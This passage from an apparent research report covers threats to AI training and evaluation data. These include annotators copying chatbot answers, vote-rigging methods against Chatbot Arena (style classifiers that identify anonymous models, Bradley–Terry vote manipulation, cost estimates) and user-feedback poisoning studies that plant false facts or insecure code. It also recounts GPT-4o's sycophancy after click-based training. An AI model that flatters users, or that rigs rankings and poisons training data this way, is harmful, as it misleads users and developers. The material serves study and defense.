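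The experiment showed that such text can change a model, but the model received the articles in a concentrated dose after pretraining. Commercial models' Chinese and English answers may also differ because censorship removes criticism from the rest of the Chinese web, or because companies tune their models differently in each language. Still, the large measured share, the memorized phrases and the experimental effect together are much stronger evidence than anything available for Pravda. State media's share is even larger in some smaller languages, which Graf and colleagues considered more exposed. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, compared with 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

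Messing, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, repeated the phrase test on 2026 models and found that the newer models completed state-media phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. Researchers could apply the same test to Pravda. The network translates articles in bulk, so some of its English wording probably appears nowhere else. A model that completed such phrases with search switched off would very likely have trained on the network's pages.

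## Paid annotators who let a language model do the work

Developers pay annotators for human judgement, but an annotator can paste the task into a chatbot and submit its reply. LLM-assisted participants are people who use a large language model (LLM) to produce some or all of the answers they submit as their own. Some only want help with wording, while others hand over the whole task. Unlike propaganda, annotators' labels don't have to get past crawlers and filters before a model can learn from them, because the developer ordered them and plans to use them.

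### When copying pays

Suppose a task pays w, and an annotator who gets caught copying loses that pay plus a further amount L, such as the work she would have received later. If her chance of getting caught is p, copying costs her p(w + L) on average. It pays when:

value of time saved > p(w + L)

If a chatbot saves an annotator 8 minutes and she values her time at $0.20 a minute, copying its answer saves her $1.60. If getting caught costs her the $2 pay and a further $6, she comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of detection is below 1.60/8, or 20%. If she could easily return under another account, the further loss might be only $1, and the threshold would rise to 1.60/3, or about 53%.

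On Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, workers' risk of losing pay for using a language model seems tiny. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with records of their 712,930 Prolific submissions. They looked for chats in which ChatGPT supplied part of the answer during a task. The researchers running the studies paid for 99.6% of these assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the chat contained the study's ban on AI.

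If p is 0.4%, the expected cost in the example is about three cents, or ten seconds of the annotator's time, so almost everyone would be expected to copy. Yet ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions.

Workers may overestimate the risk or the penalty. Someone who believed that a single rejection could cost her a little over $400 in future earnings would stay honest even at a 0.4% risk. Conscience also matters. In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), the sociologist Janet Xu recalls that many participants who avoided LLMs described using them as cheating. Copying may also save less time than it seems to. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that suspected LLM users took a median of 607 seconds to complete a survey, compared with 372 seconds for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

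### How common it is

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of this practice, based on a single task. In June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 to summarize a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT's release and summaries ChatGPT generated, then applied it to 46 summaries from the workers. It classified 33% or 46% of them as LLM-generated, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, and the task was tedious for people but easy for a chatbot.

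That July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of the summaries came from LLMs. In a further experiment with 720 workers, they measured LLM use in three ways. For the workers under no restrictions, the classifier's estimate was 27.6%, 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT, and strict rules based on impossibly fast work or pasted fragments of the ChatGPT interface flagged 10.9%.

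In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, 34% reported having used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). Fewer than 10% said they did so very often, according to Zulkey.

Studies that recorded typing in 2025 found lower rates on Prolific. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, concluded that about 9% of 928 participants had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. In a short survey about drones and privacy, Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using an LLM. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

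The Mechanical Turk figure may come from fewer than 49 people, because 40.8% of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimated that 33% to 56% of the accounts in two other studies on the platform probably belonged to people who controlled several accounts.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed LLM use. They relied mainly on writing style and unusually fast completion to detect it, and only five used detection software. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

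| Study | Work and platform | What the figure counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Summaries, Mechanical Turk | Summaries | Classifier, checked with keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Summaries, Prolific | Summaries | Classifier | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025 | Open-ended survey questions, Prolific | People who had used an LLM | Self-report | 34% |
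| Asher and colleagues, 2025 data | Three studies, Prolific | Participants | Keystrokes | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 data | One survey, Prolific | Participants | Copy-paste records and self-report | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 data | Same survey, Mechanical Turk | Participants | Copy-paste records and self-report | 83.7% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues, 2025–26 | Free-text crowdsourcing | Researchers who had observed LLM use | Self-report | 44% |
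| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–26 data | All kinds of studies, Prolific | Submissions | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend in copying. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions, and 1% of all submissions were assisted. The workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many chances to use it once. Likewise, the 44% would rise if each researcher ran more studies, even if workers behaved the same way.

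The team also surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, and 11% said they had used AI on a study. An indirect method that hid individual answers put the share at 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If weekly users in general resemble the 408 donors, at least 43% of the survey sample had used it on a study, about three times the indirect estimate. But the donors were experienced workers, so the true share could be lower.

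Of these studies, only Sehgal and colleagues' applied one method to the same workers over several years, and it found no detectable increase. It covers a single platform and may miss some use, since three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots. It also selected weekly ChatGPT users, which would raise the estimate. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out lowers the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%.

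Estimates of how often AI agents complete surveys without a person vary just as much. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, and thought even those were more likely to be old-fashioned bots. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found failure rates between 6% and 41% on seven platforms.

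### Warnings and copy-paste blocks

The 720 workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment each received one of three requests and one of three page designs. The indirect request asked for a summary "in your own words". The direct request told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said the researchers would be monitoring them. Some workers saw the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text, and others could not copy or paste at all. The classifier estimated LLM use as follows.

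| | Normal page | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut the estimate by more than 40%. Each group had only about 80 workers, so small differences between groups mean little, but across the whole experiment every measure except the indirect request had a statistically significant effect. The results fit the incentive formula, since a warning about monitoring raises the p that workers expect and an obstacle reduces the time they save. According to the version published in 2025, workers who admitted using an LLM finished 21.9% faster overall, but LLM users saved no significant time when the page had an obstacle.

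Both measures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request left out more of the abstract's key terms. Disabling paste removes one of the best signs of LLM use, so workers who still copy are harder to detect.

Xu and Malkin had less success preventing LLM use. They flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to agree not to use AI, compared with four in the group without the request, but that difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copy and paste for 51 participants. By their estimate, at least 27.5% may still have used an LLM, and 29.4% gave junk answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it.

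### Inside the labeling firms

These studies mostly concern academic research, and none measures LLM use inside a company that labels data for AI developers. Evidence about such companies comes from leaked documents, contractors, and reporters who posed as workers.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that multiple contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that internal rules for the evaluation tasks ban ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and AI detectors. The dismissals are evidence that a ban is enforced, but they don't show how much AI-written work went unnoticed.

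Internal documents also point to a problem at Scale AI, a large labeling company that worked for Google until Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Inc. magazine obtained the documents, and Landymore summarizes them in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. They cover a program to train Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024, and describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI text.

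Other claims about the program rest on accounts from former contractors, who told Inc. that many spammers were paid and that some who were caught hid their location to return. If so, their further loss L was small. A Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. The documents show that bad submissions arrived and that managers knew, but not how many reached Google.

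Some annotators work under another person's name. Outlier, which Scale AI owns, pays according to local wages, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Europe. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posing as a Spanish resident gave his phone number to a man with a Kenyan number, who began opening an Outlier account through an internet connection that appeared to be in Spain. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for his photo ID. Separately, he paid a seller $100 for a ready-made account and never received it.

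The reporters also advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said the owner of a Canadian account was already paying him 50%, and another sent screenshots of work on an Italian account. These conversations show a market for accounts, but the reporters did not complete a purchase or watch anyone work on a rented one. Sellers' claims, such as being able to supply ten new accounts a day, are unverified. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor passes an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

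A rented account can damage a dataset even if the person using it works carefully and without AI. For example, a developer who wants to know which answers Italians prefer would record the wrong preferences if a non-Italian rented an Italian's account. Renting also makes bans a weaker deterrent against copying from a language model, because the banned account is in the owner's name, not the renter's.

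### The workers' side

Some annotators copy from AI because their work is badly designed. According to Zulkey, people in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey most often used AI for help expressing their thoughts, and many used it when instructions were unclear. A ban on Grammarly treats correcting a sentence much like generating an answer, and a ban on AI detectors keeps careful workers from checking whether their own prose will look suspicious.

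Complaints about pay and management are common in the industry, though conditions vary. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* alleges that Scale AI deliberately gave workers tasks that did not match their skills to justify low pay. Bitter (2026) reports in *High pay, chaotic scheduling* that four contractors for Uber's AI training business told Business Insider it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held, but they also described disorganized schedules and unexplained dismissals.

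Low pay does not fully explain copying. Both Mechanical Turk studies paid roughly $15 an hour by the researchers' estimates, and both found a lot of copying. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found more language model assistance on better-paid tasks, perhaps because those tasks were harder. Higher pay gives workers who copy more to lose, but at a detection rate of 0.4%, each extra dollar adds less than half a cent to their expected loss.

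Firms and researchers also punish people on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers who had seen LLM use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, though the signs they relied on most were subjective or had other explanations. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, that labeled contractors by name as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". Memos in the Google program called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. Wrongful rejection seems to be rare on Prolific, where researchers paid for 99.7% of unassisted submissions.

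False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the firm mistakenly punishes an honest annotator with probability q, copying raises her risk only from q to p, so it is profitable when the time saved is worth more than (p − q)(w + L). In the earlier example, a firm that catches 30% of copyists and never accuses anyone falsely makes copying unprofitable, because the expected cost of $2.40 exceeds the $1.60 saved. If the firm also punishes 15% of honest annotators, the extra expected cost of copying falls to $1.20, which is less than the $1.60 saved, so copying becomes profitable.

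### What copying does to preference data

Answers from LLMs resemble one another more than answers from people do. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier labeled as LLM-written scored 45.6% on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for those it labeled as human-written. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected LLM users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. However, 41 of the 46 were on Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so the platforms may explain part of the difference.

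When many study participants submit LLM answers as their own, researchers can also underestimate prejudice. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared LLM answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The LLM answers were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups, while the human answers included more dehumanizing descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

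In preference data, annotators who copy a chatbot's choices can shrink a minority or create a false majority. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer and 30 prefer a detailed one. If 40 annotators chosen at random copy a chatbot that always picks the short answer, the expected result is 82 to 18, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers rises from 0.85 to 1.52. If the chatbot always picks the detailed answer, the expected result is 42 to 58, and the developer would train the assistant towards the answer that most people like less. On average, 29 copyists are enough to reverse the majority in this example.

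At the 1% rate on Prolific, the 70% majority would become 69.3% or 70.3%, a negligible change. The danger is greater in a small project, where one heavy chatbot user could supply many of the labels. Annotators also use chatbots for more than long written answers. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% included subjective or personal answers, such as attitudes and evaluations.

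A reward model trained on choices that annotators copied from a chatbot would steer the new assistant towards answers the chatbot rates highly. If contractors use ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's answers, their labels are unlikely to expose faults that the model fails to detect. This follows from how reward models work, but the prevalence studies did not train models to measure the effect.

### When a model's labels are better

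Answers copied from a language model are often good. Veselovsky and colleagues cite early work in which LLMs labeled data more accurately than crowd workers and even experts. In their own Prolific experiment, the apparent LLM summaries kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for the human ones. Participants flagged by Asher and colleagues outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Quality checks that reward accuracy, including some of the statistical methods for scoring annotators, may therefore favor annotators who copy.

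Accepting a model's labels is easiest to justify when the answer can be checked against an outside standard, as with the date in a contract or the language of a sentence. That justification doesn't extend to labels that record an annotator's preferences, personal experience or sense of what counts as rude in their town, or to labels meant to test the model that produced them.

Researchers hold similar views. Of the 120 who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use, 61 would allow some LLM help, most often for correcting grammar, and 14 would never allow it. Accuracy is also a poor argument for secretly copying a model's labels, because a developer who wants those labels can usually get them more cheaply by running the model directly. The developer can then record which model produced them and count its answers only once.

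## Coordinated votes and ratings from users

Developers can dismiss annotators who cheat, but leaderboard votes and approval clicks come from anyone who visits the site or uses the chatbot. Someone who wants to influence them can open many accounts or pay other people to participate. Most of the evidence comes from simulations on past votes and experiments on small models, partly because researchers did not want to corrupt live systems.

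### Recognizing an anonymous model

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, so a voter who wants to help one model has to recognize it from its answer. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested this on seven models, and the most effective question got the name of the model or its developer more than 90% of the time. But models usually give only a family name, such as "Llama", and the site discards votes from conversations that mention such a name.

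Models also differ in style. The researchers chose 200 prompts in each of eight categories and collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 22 models. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish one target model's answers from the other models' answers. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only the answer's length was right 63–78% of the time. One that counted how often each word appeared was right 92–96% of the time on ordinary English prompts, and more than 95% of the time for most models on the best type of prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a question in another language.

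A voter can therefore build the classifier in advance, submit one of the same prompts to the leaderboard, and vote only when an answer matches the target model's style. A company promoting its own model can do this more easily because it can log every answer the model gives and look for an exact match.

### How many votes it takes

To estimate the effort involved, the researchers added simulated votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. They assumed that the voter would recognize the target with 95% accuracy and abstain when it seemed to be absent. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the voter submits, whether or not a vote follows.

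| Target model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Attackers spend most of their effort waiting for the target model to appear. With about 130 models on the leaderboard and two in each battle, a given model appears in roughly one battle in 65.

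The target's rarity also makes 95% accuracy less useful than it sounds. If the classifier checks both answers in 1,000 battles and errs on 5% of the answers, it will spot the target in about 15 battles and wrongly report it in about 95. The 696 votes seem to exclude votes cast on these false alarms, because 696 is 1.5% of the interactions, the same as the share of battles that include the target. A real operator would need a stricter test, and probably more interactions, to avoid voting for other models by mistake.

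Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes in battles that don't include the target can still help it. The Bradley–Terry formula fits all the models' scores together, so a vote on any pair can change the other models' scores. Suppose the target has often beaten model B. A vote for B over model C raises B's score, which also raises the target's score because its earlier wins over B now count as wins over a stronger opponent. For each battle, the team's software identified both models, tried every possible vote, and chose the one that most helped the target against the model one place above it.

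In simulations, again on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose one place over about 27,000 ordinary new votes and 15 places with rigging. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their "hundreds" are comparable to the 45,000 interactions in the table, not the 696 votes. However, their main examples are small open models, and the result does not show that hundreds of votes would put a model in first place.

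### Two votes out of 57,477

A leaderboard can also depend on a few votes even when nobody is trying to rig it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. In a public dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

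In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large influence on Bradley–Terry scores. Each result pulls a model's score up or down in proportion to the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. That difference is −0.5 when a model loses an even match and −0.95 when it loses a match it had a 95% chance of winning.

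The two votes are a worst case, chosen from tens of thousands, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. A small coordinated group could decide a contest that close, but it would need many more votes to make a weak model win. Close contests are also common outside AI. For example, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two teams in a ranking of the NBA.

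MT-Bench, a test in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions explain the difference. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wider gap between the best two would also make the ranking more stable.

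According to the betting-information site DeFi Rate, contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket pay out based on which model is first on the platform's text leaderboard. If two models were nearly tied for first, someone who had bet on the second-place model would need to raise it only one place until the contract settled to win.

### What the defenses cost an operator

The researchers who simulated the 696 votes also worked with Chatbot Arena on defenses, which they judged by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

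total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number the site allows each account, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without defenses, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total cost is close to the price of the classifier, which the team put at $440.

Suppose instead that the site allows 50 interactions per account, a usable account costs $2, and passing each automated bot test costs 0.2 cents. The 45,000 interactions would require 900 accounts, which would cost $1,800 in total. Adding $90 for the tests and $440 for the classifier brings the total to $2,330. A limit of ten interactions per account would raise it to $9,530. Stricter limits also affect honest visitors. The paper suggests basing the limit on ordinary use, such as the median number of prompts per user, but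 a limit at the median would restrict almost half of them.

If the site rejected repeated prompts, the operator's costs could rise, because each prompt would need a new classifier at about $2.20. The total would be about $1,500 if the site counted only prompts that led to votes, or $99,000 if it counted every interaction. This defense fails if the operator can recognize the target without a classifier, for example through a hidden watermark.

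Sites can also look for suspicious voting patterns. One test in the paper calculates how likely an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users look as unusual. The test caught simulated voters who always supported the target and otherwise chose at random, but not those who followed the public ranking in all other battles. The site could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate.

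According to the paper, none of these measures would reliably stop an operator who hires many real people. At 30 seconds each, 45,000 interactions would take 375 hours. At $15 an hour, the labor would cost about $5,600, a small marketing expense for a company promoting a model.

When the paper appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already used bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and a further test for bots. Its operators said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a well-disguised campaign would look like ordinary voting. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes and profited from bets on the ranking. That claim remains unverified, and the operators responded that their defenses filter out such votes.

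The platform, now called Arena, emphasizes transparency in its 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can audit the results, and it has logged changes to its method since July 2025. The policy does not mention vote fraud, bots or limits on each voter, although Arena may still have defenses against manipulation. Openness can also help people rig votes, because the more effective version of Min and colleagues' method relies on past votes.

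Arena lists a model once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. A new model's score is easier to manipulate because each extra vote carries more weight. Fifty additional wins would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 52.4% if it had 1,000 votes, but only to 50.1% if it had 20,000. Arena also gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. If that data includes rigged votes, they could distort the models' training as well as their rankings.

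### Rewarding a false claim

Users' ratings of a model's answers can reach training more directly. A user can choose the prompt and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but cannot write the answer. This appears to protect the developer, because users can reward a false claim only after the model has generated it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a user might get around this. The user sets up a conversation in which the model is about equally likely to produce the truth or the false claim, then approves the answer whenever it contains the false claim. The even odds matter because the user can't reward a claim the model never produces, and training would change little if the model already produced it every time. The user hopes the model will later repeat the claim when someone asks an ordinary question.

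The researchers tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on another model of about the same size. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% rewarded the false content and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. They trained the models with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from approvals and disapprovals of individual answers and doesn't need pairs.

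They first measured what someone with direct access to the training data could achieve, by writing the false answers into the data and marking them as approved. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Feedback training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, but this experiment didn't measure what a user could do with clicks.

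An ordinary user had much less success:

| Content that the user rewarded | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Model returned to its original answer |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Model returned to its original answer |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so picking the invented animal 51% of the time is close to chance. The 65% figure came from a version in which the rewarded conversation also included the question the researchers later asked.

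On open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the model mostly did not repeat the false facts, even when the team raised the poisoned share to 40% of 5,000 examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. For the invented animal, training had to replace the model's existing answer with a new one.

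In the financial news test, the attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The 73% applies only to multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. If so, adding unrelated feedback would offer little protection.

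The attack barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss it. When the researchers used the same kind of conversation with GPT-5, it produced the false claim 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on the result, so this shows only that a much stronger model will generate the false text that the attack needs.

### When a learned preference does not become an answer

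Training on pairs of answers seems to produce weaker effects, at least in these experiments. Hillel and colleagues reported effects of about 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions when they switched to direct preference optimization (DPO). They call this comparable to KTO, but the effects are far below the 51% and 65% in their main test.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a model preferring an answer and giving it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* is mostly about poisoned datasets that developers adopt because training on them improves benchmark scores. In an additional test, the researchers used DPO to teach two models to express negative views of AI whenever a prompt concerned AI. They poisoned one training pair in ten by marking the negative answer as the better one.

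| Model | Poisoned training pairs on which the model preferred the negative answer, before → after | New prompts on which it gave a negative answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues, who ran each configuration only once, suggest that the difference may arise because DPO compares the relative probabilities of two given answers. Suppose a model originally gives the negative answer a probability of one in a billion and the neutral answer one in a million. Training could lower the neutral answer to one in a trillion and leave the negative one unchanged. The model would then prefer the negative answer by a thousand to one, yet almost never write it, because most of the probability lies with answers outside the pair.

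Poisoning can also transfer strongly through DPO, however. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that answers questions about images. On one task, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80% of the time, and the effect persisted through further training on the same data. The attackers in both papers wrote the training pairs themselves. Ordinary users can only vote on or rate responses, so even the weak results overstate what they could achieve.

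*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical analysis of how many poisoned preferences an attacker needs to force a particular behavior. It also suggests that the choice of behavior matters. The further that behavior is from the starting model's, the more DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with training through a reward model. The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can construct almost any comparison, so it does not predict how many clicks a real campaign would need.

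### Sincere clicks can mislead too

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it believed this had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy. No one had to coordinate the users for this to happen. Many people like answers that agree with them, so training on their approval rewards agreement even when they are wrong.

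Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned to appeal to voters, to Arena's leaderboard, where it reached second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Its answers were expressive and full of emojis, unlike those of the public version. The votes may have been sincere, but they ranked a model that most people could not use. Arena now requires developers who publish a score before a model's release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

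Detecting fake accounts would not have prevented either problem. A developer can draw the wrong conclusion even from a million independent clicks if users reward something other than what the developer wants.

### Filtering, capping and mixing feedback

Commercial developers don't have to train on every click, and the laboratory results are most worrying for those that do. Hillel and colleagues used open models without the private safeguards that commercial systems may have, so their success rates can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. The results do help show which safeguards are likely to matter.

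Filters could use the conversation as well as the vote. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, the false claim came from the user's prompt, so a developer could ignore approvals of answers that mostly repeat what the user supplied. This would also discard honest feedback from people who asked the chatbot to edit or summarize their writing, unless the developer kept those approvals for judging style and excluded them only from training on facts. The filter would not catch a user who approved false claims that the model had made unprompted.

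Capping each user's influence makes an attack harder because the attack needs many examples. With a cap of five clicks per account on any one subject, a campaign would need 20 accounts to supply the 100 poisoned examples that affected the financial news test, and 1,000 accounts to supply the 5,000 that produced false answers to open questions 16% of the time. The numbers for a larger model could be very different, but the cap would at least force an attacker to coordinate multiple accounts.

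Mixing in other feedback is more useful when that feedback covers the same subject. Hillel and colleagues diluted the poisoned examples with unrelated ones, which do not seem to have opposed them. If a developer also had trained annotators compare true and false answers about the same financial event, their choices would directly counteract the campaign. The study did not test this, but it is a reasonable inference from how the training works. Such comparisons would help most with popular subjects, since a developer is unlikely to have independent judgements about an obscure company or an invented animal.

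Before releasing an updated model, developers could also collect claims that received a sudden burst of approval, ask the model about them in ordinary wording, and compare its answers with those of the previous version. The questions would need to be open-ended, because multiple-choice results exaggerated the effect on facts and slightly understated it for insecure code.

The cap is probably the simplest of these measures to apply, but it limits clicks per account, not per person. One person with 20 accounts could still supply the same 100 clicks, and so could 20 people working for the same payer.

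## Finding many accounts run by one person

A limit on each account is only useful if people cannot easily open sybils, which are extra accounts presented as separate people. Much of the public evidence about finding sybils comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone can see payments and projects have given away large sums to accounts that met certain rules.

### Why nobody can guarantee separate identities

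*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, a member can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on other members.

A direct test of whether accounts belong to different people has to be a task that one person could not complete for all of them. Suppose a forum makes every new account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. Someone with a machine 50 times as fast can pass as 50 people. Even that limit holds only if all the accounts have to solve the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, a single laptop can create a new account every minute indefinitely.

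Relying on other members also fails. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has ten accounts can use them to admit any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker needs only one laptop. With 1,000 honest members, he can persuade ten of them under one name, the next ten under another, and so on, until he has 100 identities.

Without an authority to certify identities, a system would need members with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone carries out at the same time, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network. Many systems therefore depend on an authority, sometimes without acknowledging it. A site that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to get. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*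 later reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either proposed certification by an authority or offered no solution.

Douceur's argument rules out a guarantee, but a site can still make extra accounts expensive or look for signs that accounts belong together.

### When farming a giveaway pays

An airdrop is a free distribution of cryptocurrency tokens to accounts that meet activity rules. Farmers open many accounts in order to collect many shares. If each account brings in R, costs c to run, and the farmer spends F on software, then n accounts earn:

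profit = n(R − c) − F

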